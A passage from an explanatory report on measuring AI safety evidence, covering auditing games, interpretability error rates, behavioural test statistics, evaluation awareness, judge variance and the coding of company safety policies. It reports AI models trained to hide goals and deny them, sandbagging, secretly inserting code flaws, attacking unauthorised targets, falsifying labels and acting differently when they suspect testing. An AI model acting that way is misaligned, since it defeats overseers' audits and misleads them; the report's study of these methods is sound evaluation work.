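An auditing game tests a whole investigation, including both the people and their tools. In Anthropic's 2025 game, researchers trained a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing the automated graders that score models in training, then trained it not to confess. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes this as the company's only major exercise in which it worked hard to make the planted trait difficult to discover.

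Three out of four is encouraging, but all the teams examined the same model, so it isn't a hit rate across models. Estimating a false-alarm rate would require teams to investigate clean models as well.

*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator replaced the human teams and examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and did not use activations.

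The tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than without them. A tool's hit rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which method produces behaviour most like a natural fault. Sheshadri and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any one of ten guesses was right, and they included no clean models. Their benchmark is good for comparing tools, but an assessor could not calculate a likelihood ratio from it.

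Anthropic has run one exercise that included harmless models, in which a person and an automated agent identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to establish much about a method's false-positive rate, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both one time in four.

### Features without error rates

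Google DeepMind's 2025 study tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task with a clear right answer. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including some with unfamiliar tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. An ordinary probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. Classifiers built from about 20 sparse autoencoder features fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

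Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would carry over to new situations better than thousands of raw numbers. They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The features had still helped them find a flaw in their data. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but it turned out to respond to question marks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions about classification and found that simpler methods could also catch such flaws.

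Later work suggests a reason for the poor results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check the answers. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the features are real. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that favourable and unfavourable studies need not contradict each other, because they select and combine features differently and use different baselines. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on average, but for one group of models they raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

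In that case the feature gave the investigator a lead, which it then checked by questioning the model. A feature found by inspection has no error rate of its own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) illustrates this problem in a model trained to underperform on purpose. After the game, when the researchers knew the answer, they searched the model's features and found one labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect. It was much more active on tests than in ordinary chat. They considered such features weak evidence at most, and remained divided on whether sparse autoencoders would have helped during the game.

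That feature was number 17,006 in its dictionary, so the dictionary holds at least about 17,000 features. If one in a thousand looks suspicious by chance, an honest model will have about 17 suspicious features or more. To get an error rate, researchers would have to fix the feature and a threshold, then count alarms on new altered and clean models. The readout suggesting that Anthropic's coding model knew it had never run its tests also lacks an error rate. It is informative about that transcript, but nobody has reported how often such readouts appear when a model makes an honest mistake.

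Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved towards methods that it can check on concrete tasks. The team's leader cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

### Interpretability in risk reports

Developers already use interpretability when they assess their own models, mostly without error rates. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, Anthropic labels the interpretability work "exploratory". Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that they would have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many contexts. It did not think they were likely to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts they hadn't studied.

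These are hit rates expressed in words instead of numbers, with a different one for each hypothesis. Finding nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against a pervasive bad goal, but weak evidence against a conditional one like that of the Bird Labs model. The report gives no figures for either hit rate and no false-alarm rate. Anthropic also says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from them alone.

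Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, gives interpretability a similar supporting role and calls the amount of such work on recent models "limited". The most specific use was steering against evaluation awareness, in which researchers suppressed the representations associated with being tested and reran the behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some evidence that the model wasn't behaving well only because it thought it was being tested. However, Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal misalignment that a model shows only when it believes a situation is real, which leaves the method's hit rate unknown.

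The update also reports that Anthropic trained a model to insert flaws into code, but only after several sessions that shared a memory file, and that the company's alignment audit failed to detect the problem. Separate monitoring of the model's actions did catch it. All of the earlier exercises had ended in detection, so a reader who knew only about those would have had too much confidence in the audit.

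### Results in different units

These findings include AUROCs, balanced accuracies, shares of successful investigations and changes in behaviour under steering. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban declined to pool effects across incompatible outcomes. The same caution applies within interpretability, because an average of an AUROC of 0.90 and an investigation success rate of 58% has no meaning.

Converting all the evidence to likelihood ratios would help, but many published results don't include the necessary numbers. An AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it is a poor guide to the hit rate at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by models that use tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified information. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of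 1%.

The probe's 56.8% hit rate is per task attempt, but its 2% false-alarm rate is per turn, so dividing one by the other to get 28 does not give a valid likelihood ratio. If each honest attempt had 20 turns, each with an independent 2% chance of an alarm, about a third of honest attempts would set off the probe at least once, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1.7. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts from Gemini, so its alarms are not direct evidence about Gemini's internals.

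A usable entry for developer A would therefore have to specify what counts as one case. It might record that the probe, at a threshold fixed in advance, flagged the released version of A's model, and that it had flagged 80 of 100 models trained to lie about payments and 5 of 100 clean ones. It should also include the reasons for expecting a model that learned to lie by accident to resemble internally one trained to lie. Without such reasons, the ratio of 16 between those two rates applies only to the models in the experiment.

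## Turning behavioural tests into rates with honest uncertainty

In the behavioural tests of the two invented developers' models, A's took no harmful actions in 300 trials and B's took 6, so their rates are 0% and 2%. These rates depend on several choices by the assessor, though they look easier to use than the probe's alarm. Another assessor could test the same two models and get quite different figures.

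### From prompt to rate

The assessor first writes or collects the prompts, which determine the situations that the rate covers. Small changes in their wording can greatly change the rate. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, into simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

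A model's measured rate also depends on the test settings, including its tools and standing instructions. In simulated workplaces, OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, caused them in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When both models had a policy explaining when to ask the user for confirmation, as they do by default for users, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's in the first setting and less than three times Astra's in the second.

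A grader, usually another language model (a "judge") working from a written rubric, decides whether each response counts as harmful. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* compared five scoring methods on the same answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. The benchmark's own scorer, which treats almost anything resembling an answer as unsafe, marked 97% of the answers unsafe. The other four marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The lowest figure came from the JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details.

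Even the final division requires a choice about which runs to count. Suppose B's assessor had started 400 runs, and 100 had crashed before the model could do any harm. Counting the crashed runs as safe would give B a rate of 1.5% instead of 2%.

### What 300 trials can rule out

A clean record does not show that the true rate is zero. If a model takes a harmful action with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

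(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.010

If A's true rate were above 1.0%, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. For B, the assessor adds up the chances of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6 harmful actions, and finds the rate at which the total is 5%:

Σ C(300, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over *k* = 0 to 6, so *p* ≈ 0.039

| Invented data | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
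|---|---|---|
| Developer A: 0 in 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Developer B: 6 in 300 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

If the bank's model handled 10,000 payments a day, a rate of 1.0% would mean 100 harmful actions a day, which A's clean record can't rule out. After *n* trials with no harmful actions, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000.

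The results are still fairly good evidence that B's model misbehaves more often than A's in these tests. If the two models misbehaved at the same rate, there would be about a 1.5% chance that all six harmful actions came from B's.

These calculations assume that each trial adds new information. Suppose A's 300 trials were 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the model did the same thing on every repeat. The assessor would have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 9.5%. Published results often have this problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that several benchmarks calculate their intervals only from repeated runs of the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, the published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to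 each other in the ranking. When Messing also counted variation between tasks and between the software set-ups around the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

The bound also covers only situations like those in the test. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. The caution seems well founded, since Astra went outside the exercise in 12% of the AI Security Institute's runs. More trials with the planted target would have moved the bound closer to zero without revealing that behaviour.

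### Swapping prompts and scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* directly tested how much the prompts and the scoring matter. It used five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers, so they might be expected to agree. It separated each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions, rubric and scale. For 13 open models, it then applied every scorer to the answers from every set of prompts, giving 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that same answer, so randomness in the answers could not explain differences between scorers.

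Changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. This pattern held for 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small. They also changed the judge model, the rubric and the scale together, so the results can't show which of these was responsible.

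The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, gave the steadiest results across prompt sets (a standard deviation of 0.056). The HarmEval scorer, which flags anything that raises an ethical concern, varied more than twice as much (0.139). HarmEval's prompts also produced the most disagreement among scorers. An automatic filter had selected them for highly toxic wording, whereas the prompts that produced the least disagreement came from benchmarks that selected for specific, answerable requests. An assessor who wants a stable rate should probably prefer such requests and a strict rubric, although a strict rubric will miss vaguer answers that someone might reasonably consider harmful.

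The instability matters most for models in the middle of the ranking. The researchers left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer here because it marked nearly everything unsafe and so barely distinguished between models. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models under every remaining combination, and two models altered to stop refusing requests stayed among the four least safe. But a model adapted for finance moved by nine places depending on the combination, and a medical model moved by six. Most buyers already know that a model without refusals is risky. They are more likely to be choosing between models in the middle, where the choice of benchmark can reverse the order.

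The researchers also tested whether different benchmarks' rankings for the same harm agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings for different harms. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
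| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories pass, three of them by less than 0.01. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure fraud or physical harm separately, because a model that does well on one concrete harm tends to do well on the others. The failures at the bottom are much clearer, as with privacy, where a model's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another.

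Many of the disputed prompts fall between discussing a harm and assisting with it. One type is a question about how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers count a substantive explanation as unsafe, while others do so only if it gives step-by-step detail. The researchers matched categories by their labels, so the benchmarks may also have included different kinds of request under "privacy". Either way, a single average for "harmfulness" would hide that some categories are much less comparable than others.

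### Strict judges and selective reporting

A judge's strictness affects every response it grades, so grading more responses does not average it out. Messing divides the uncertainty in an average score into its sources. In simplified form, with *N* responses and *M* judges, the variance of the average is

Var = *σ*²(response)/*N* + *σ*²(judge)/*M* + *σ*²(response × judge)/(*NM*) + …

The first term accounts for some responses being more harmful than others, the second for some judges being stricter overall, and the third for judges disagreeing about particular responses. Increasing the number of responses from 300 to 3,000 divides the first and third terms by ten but doesn't change the second.

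Messing applied the full version to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the work and employs Messing as a contractor. Three judges graded 141 responses from four leading models. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. A further 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions, although the wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. The combined share from these three judge-related terms stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn, so one unusual judge does not explain the result.

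In this application and another on political ideology, standard errors calculated the usual way were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so corrected intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error on AILuminate by about half at nine times the cost. Running every combination many times would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

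*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a platform with 46 tests of safety, security and privacy, scored everything with two general-purpose judges and found much closer, near-perfect agreement. It compared averages over whole groups of tests, where disagreements about single responses can cancel out. The two findings are also compatible because the judges could account for most of the variance in the AILuminate ratings even though that variance was small. About 94% of those ratings were "safe", and the disagreement was concentrated in the few borderline cases.

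A few borderline cases would matter for developers A and B, whose results differ by only six actions. If a stricter judge found three harmful actions in A's record and a more lenient one excused three of B's, the two models would be tied.

Developers can exploit this noise by testing several versions and reporting the best. Before launching its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the top score. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in a score, the expected gain from choosing the best of *K* equally good versions is

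E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z_K*)] · *σ*

where each *Z* is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions the gain is about 2*σ*. Messing estimated it for Chatbot Arena under human voting and under two arrangements in which language models replace the voters. The results are in Elo points, the scale that chess players use.

| Who chooses the better answer | Gain from best of 27, in 4,676 comparisons | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
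|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one set of instructions | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five sets of instructions | 32 | 7 |

A gain of 56 points would make a model appear to win about 58% of its comparisons with an identical one. Collecting more votes removes most of the gain under human voting but leaves most of it when there is a single judge, because the judge's quirks remain. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so these figures don't show how far anyone could inflate a safety score. But the same kind of inflation can occur whenever a score is noisy and someone can choose which result to publish, and both conditions hold for safety benchmarks. An assessor can limit this inflation by fixing the prompts, judges and number of attempts in advance and publishing every result.

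### When the model recognises the test

More trials can even make matters worse if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Let *a* be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test, *r*₁ its rate of harmful actions in those trials, and *r*₂ its rate in the others. As the number of trials grows, the measured rate approaches

*a* · *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *r*₂

If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its real rate is close to *r*₂. Suppose it recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in them, but takes a harmful action in 2% of the other half. The measured rate will approach 1% as the number of trials grows. With 3 harmful actions in 300 trials, the upper bound would be 2.6%, which still includes the true rate of 2%. With 300 in 30,000, the estimate would be more precise, but the upper bound would be 1.1%, which excludes the true rate.

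Recent models show signs of evaluation awareness often enough for this to matter. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the GPT-6.2 Astra system card that OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn for every task. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The figure for the original work was 0.76%, though that came from a mixture of models. In Apollo Research's tests of deception and sabotage, which were more artificial, evaluation awareness appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

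In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. The 95% upper bound on Astra's rate is only about 0.25%. However, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the evaluation awareness and the short testing period.

A partial remedy is to count only the trials in which the model shows no sign of recognising the test. If A's model showed such signs in 150 of its 300 trials, the other 150 would give an upper bound of 2.0% instead of 1.0%. If it showed them in every trial, there would be no bound. OpenAI made a similar check on its coding tasks, where Astra had 34 serious flags for misaligned behaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. After OpenAI removed every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer, so openly expressed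 awareness does not explain its better result.

That check can't detect evaluation awareness that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and the news site Transformer argues that Astra's true rate of evaluation awareness may therefore be higher than measured. Activation readouts and steering could help, but neither has a known error rate.

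An assessor can't fix the problem by adding a safety margin either, because the bias can go in either direction. Astra often considered that the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are not real, the 12% rate overstates the danger. But models from other developers have described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. The institute is still investigating how much Astra's suspicions affect its behaviour.

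The statistical upper bound on a rate covers only sampling error, so each rate should be reported with the share of trials in which the model showed evaluation awareness and the rate in the remaining trials.

### Attempts, flags and dollars

Even with the bias removed, behavioural results would not share a unit. B's 2% is a share of trials. OpenAI's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks come to 0.063%, but they count only behaviour above a certain level of severity. Its results for attacks through hidden instructions in documents or web pages use two other units. On OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks on average per query. On a separate set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%. The two tests used different attacks, but the difference in counting could produce a gap of this kind by itself. An attack that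 works 0.6% of the time has about an 8.6% chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts.

Converting every score to a scale from 0 to 1 does not make equal scores mean the same thing. Deniz and colleagues do this for all 46 of their tests. Most of the scores are shares of acceptable responses, but some start as correlations between the model's judgements and people's, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0, which means no linear relation, becomes 0.5. On a refusal test, 0.5 would mean that the model gave an acceptable response half the time.

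The research nonprofit FAR.AI ranks models on its leaderboard by the estimated dollar cost of defeating their safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and does not report a rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives results for four models tested in July 2026. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that met its standard, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

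An attack counts only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, so a model could get a high price while remaining open to an attack that works on 70% of them. FAR.AI describes its figures as optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. The figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, not what anyone would pay for one. Because "more than $14,000" has no upper limit, nobody can calculate a meaningful average price for the four models, or a ratio showing how much safer the best is than the worst.

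A dollar cost is still more useful than a rate when the danger comes from a deliberate attacker. A security team can compare $58 with the money and patience a particular attacker is likely to have, and conclude that the safeguards would stop almost nobody. B's 2% would not help them judge this, because an attacker does not sample situations at random. A bank that wants to know how often a model will misdirect a payment when nobody is attacking it needs a rate instead.

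## Coding laws, policies and company practices as data

Governance evidence starts as text. For the two invented developers, someone read documents and decided which of the ten practices each developer followed. Social scientists call this coding. Another reader might have coded the same documents differently, and social scientists have standard ways of making coding repeatable.

### Writing the codebook

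A codebook lists items and gives written rules for scoring each one. "Protects whistleblowers well" is a bad item because readers will disagree about what "well" means. "Has a public policy that forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns" is better, but the rules must still specify what counts as public, which parts of the company the policy must cover and by what date it must exist. Assessors can borrow items from earlier work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists features that recur in company policies, such as the timing of tests and the procedure for updating the policy.

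The AI Pluralism Index (AIPI) measures how far the people affected by AI can influence the way companies build and use it. Its rules for evidence are unusually strict. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* gives a company no credit for a practice without a primary document, such as a charter, an audit report or a set of minutes. For full credit, the document must show who decides, how the process works and what came of it. Documents behind a login don't count, because affected people can't inspect them. Where a company's public claims conflict, coders take the more conservative reading and log the discrepancy.

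SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' safety frameworks, scores each criterion on a finer scale: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Definite commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). On external audit, the Emirati company G42 got 90% for promising annual outside audits of its compliance and expert advice on its tests. Anthropic got 75% because its outside reviews cover only whether it followed its procedures. Google DeepMind got 10% for saying it might involve outside experts.

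SaferAI then takes a weighted average within each of four dimensions and counts the dimensions equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, which average to 34% overall. The median company scored 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company that copied the best provision adopted by any of the twelve on each criterion would score only 51%. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying others on risk governance, where this "peer ceiling" is 75% and the median is 20%, but there is little to copy on risk analysis, where the ceiling is 28%.

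The choice of documents matters as much as the scale. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, counted everything a company had published. SaferAI now counts only the safety framework, partly because the earlier method favoured companies that publish more. Under the new method, Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a tracker that uses broader evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

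### Ranking the sources

Coders also need to know how much each kind of source can establish. A common-sense ranking is:

| Source | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The company must do this | Whether it complies |
| Audited practice | An outsider checked that the company did this | Whether the audit covered the substance |
| Published commitment | The company promised to do this | Whether it does, and how long the promise will last |
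| Public statement | Someone at the company said this | Nearly everything else |

The order runs roughly from what is hardest for a company to abandon to what is easiest. Ranking sources by how much they reveal about conduct would give a somewhat different order, since an audit is better evidence than a statute of what a company did last year. A codebook should therefore record the kind of source beside each code, so that a user who cares about conduct can put audits first.

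### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

Two people should code every item separately before they compare notes. The share of items on which they agree overstates how well the rules work, because two people choosing codes at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each coder assigned codes at random, using each code as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, which treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong.

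In the invented example, suppose the first coder marks five of B's ten practices as met, one as absent and four as unknown. Suppose the second marks five as met, two as absent and three as unknown, and that the two coders agree on eight practices.

*p*ₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.39

*κ* = (0.80 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.67

For developer A, each coder finds nine practices met and one absent, but they disagree about which one is absent. They again agree on eight out of ten practices. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is −0.11, worse than chance. Both coders would give A a score of 90, so the score alone would not show their disagreement.

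When one code dominates, kappa can be low even if raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one of its rating scales, although the raters gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time. Governance data are prone to this problem because most companies lack many of the practices on a demanding list. Assessors should publish the raw agreement and the full set of codes along with kappa.

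Kappa is also unstable when there are few items. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and were one point apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.74 when larger ones counted more. Changing one rating would have moved the weighted figure by about 0.13. The researchers chose the weighting before comparing any ratings, so they could not pick whichever figure looked better.

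Coders often disagree because of flaws in the codebook, and rewriting its rules can fix this. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to disagreement, kappa on the hardest part of the rubric rose from 0.52 to 0.74 after the researchers tightened the rules. The new rules required coders to support one of the codes with a verbatim quotation, apply a default to ambiguous cases and use a new code for borderline ones. Agreement on a second chatbot was almost as high, at 0.72.

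SaferAI did not have two people code each framework independently. One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored the fourth, then two colleagues reviewed the scores and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably catches mistakes, but a reviewer who has already seen a score is not an independent second coder, and SaferAI reports no kappa. Independent coding would have been especially useful for G42, which came third with 24%, because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

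SaferAI instead published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so anyone can check them. The main text also needs checking, because it gives G42 25% for internal audit in a summary list but 10% in the detailed discussion.

### Scoring what nobody knows

The AIPI scores unknown practices, such as B's four, in three ways. The first score, which Mushkani calls the evidence score, counts them as absent. It is a lower bound, because new information could only raise it. The known-only score leaves them out, and the third score counts them as met, which makes it an upper bound. The AIPI also reports coverage, the share of items for which it has evidence.

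| Invented data | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown counted as absent (lower bound) | 90 | 50 (5 of 10) |
| Unknown left out (known-only) | 90 | 83 (5 of 6) |
| Unknown counted as met (upper bound) | 90 | 90 (9 of 10) |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |

A scores 90 under every rule. B scores 40 points lower, 7 points lower or the same, depending only on how the assessor treats missing information.

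The AIPI's own pilot has far more gaps than B. OpenAI had the best known-only score, 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, with coverage of about 40%. Anthropic followed with 0.20 and about 28%. Median coverage across the group was about 18%. The paper leaves the lower bounds to the accompanying dataset, but the ranges can be estimated roughly. If coverage was the same in all four parts of the index, OpenAI's score could lie anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap so much that the known-only ranking of the two companies could easily be wrong.

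Leaving unknowns out also rewards secrecy. If B admitted that one of its four unknown practices was absent, its known-only score would fall from 83 to 71 (5 of 7), while its lower bound would stay at 50. Disclosing something never reduces a company's lower bound. Mushkani recommends the lower bound for purchasing and safety-critical uses, and the known-only score with its full range for research. That seems right for the bank in the example, provided the bank understands that 50 means B has shown five practices, not that it lacks the other five. The lower bound is also biased towards companies with the staff to document everything.

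SaferAI has no category for unknowns, so a criterion that a framework doesn't mention gets 0%. This is reasonable because SaferAI rates the document, and a document that never mentions internal audit contains no commitment to it. The same rule would be much harsher in a rating of conduct, because a company may do things it doesn't mention.

Without an explicit rule for missing evidence, each assessor makes up their own. When the Future of Life Institute's expert panel graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some members found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

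### Why a pledge is weak evidence

A published commitment is weak evidence of conduct, because a company that expects to break it gains much the same good publicity as one that means to keep it. The likelihood ratio is therefore not far above 1. Ratings can weaken the evidence further. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

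Several companies had promised, in various forms, to stop developing or releasing models if the risks became too great for their safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped these pledges. One of its reviewers noted that OpenAI's revised framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions.

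Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, is the best documented. Williams and Freund compare the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but the version released on 24 February 2026 dropped this. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, and that the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and as a "living document".

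The old pledge would have been hard to code even while it was in force. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. A coder who read only the main text would have recorded the pledge as unconditional, which is how many readers understood it.

The pledge also changed much more than Anthropic's immediate conduct did. The company kept its existing safeguards and added regular public risk reports. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, but they still believe that dropping the pledge makes it more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A score for commitments should have fallen sharply that day while a score for current safeguards stayed the same, so an index needs a separate column for each.

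Published ratings also go out of date. SaferAI's 34% rating for Anthropic is based on the May 2025 version of the company's policy, which still included the pledge. That version no longer applies, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

Companies also break promises that are still in their written policies. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where such results normally appear. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing their models' parameters against theft. A coder who gave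 equal credit for every promise would have overrated companies most on security.

### What the new laws put on record

Laws now require some of the records that assessors once relied on companies to provide voluntarily. As Anthropic notes, California, New York and the EU have begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

| Law or code | Main records |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework, supplied to the EU's AI Office, and Safety and Security Reports |
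| California's SB 53 | A public framework that also covers internal use of models, quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

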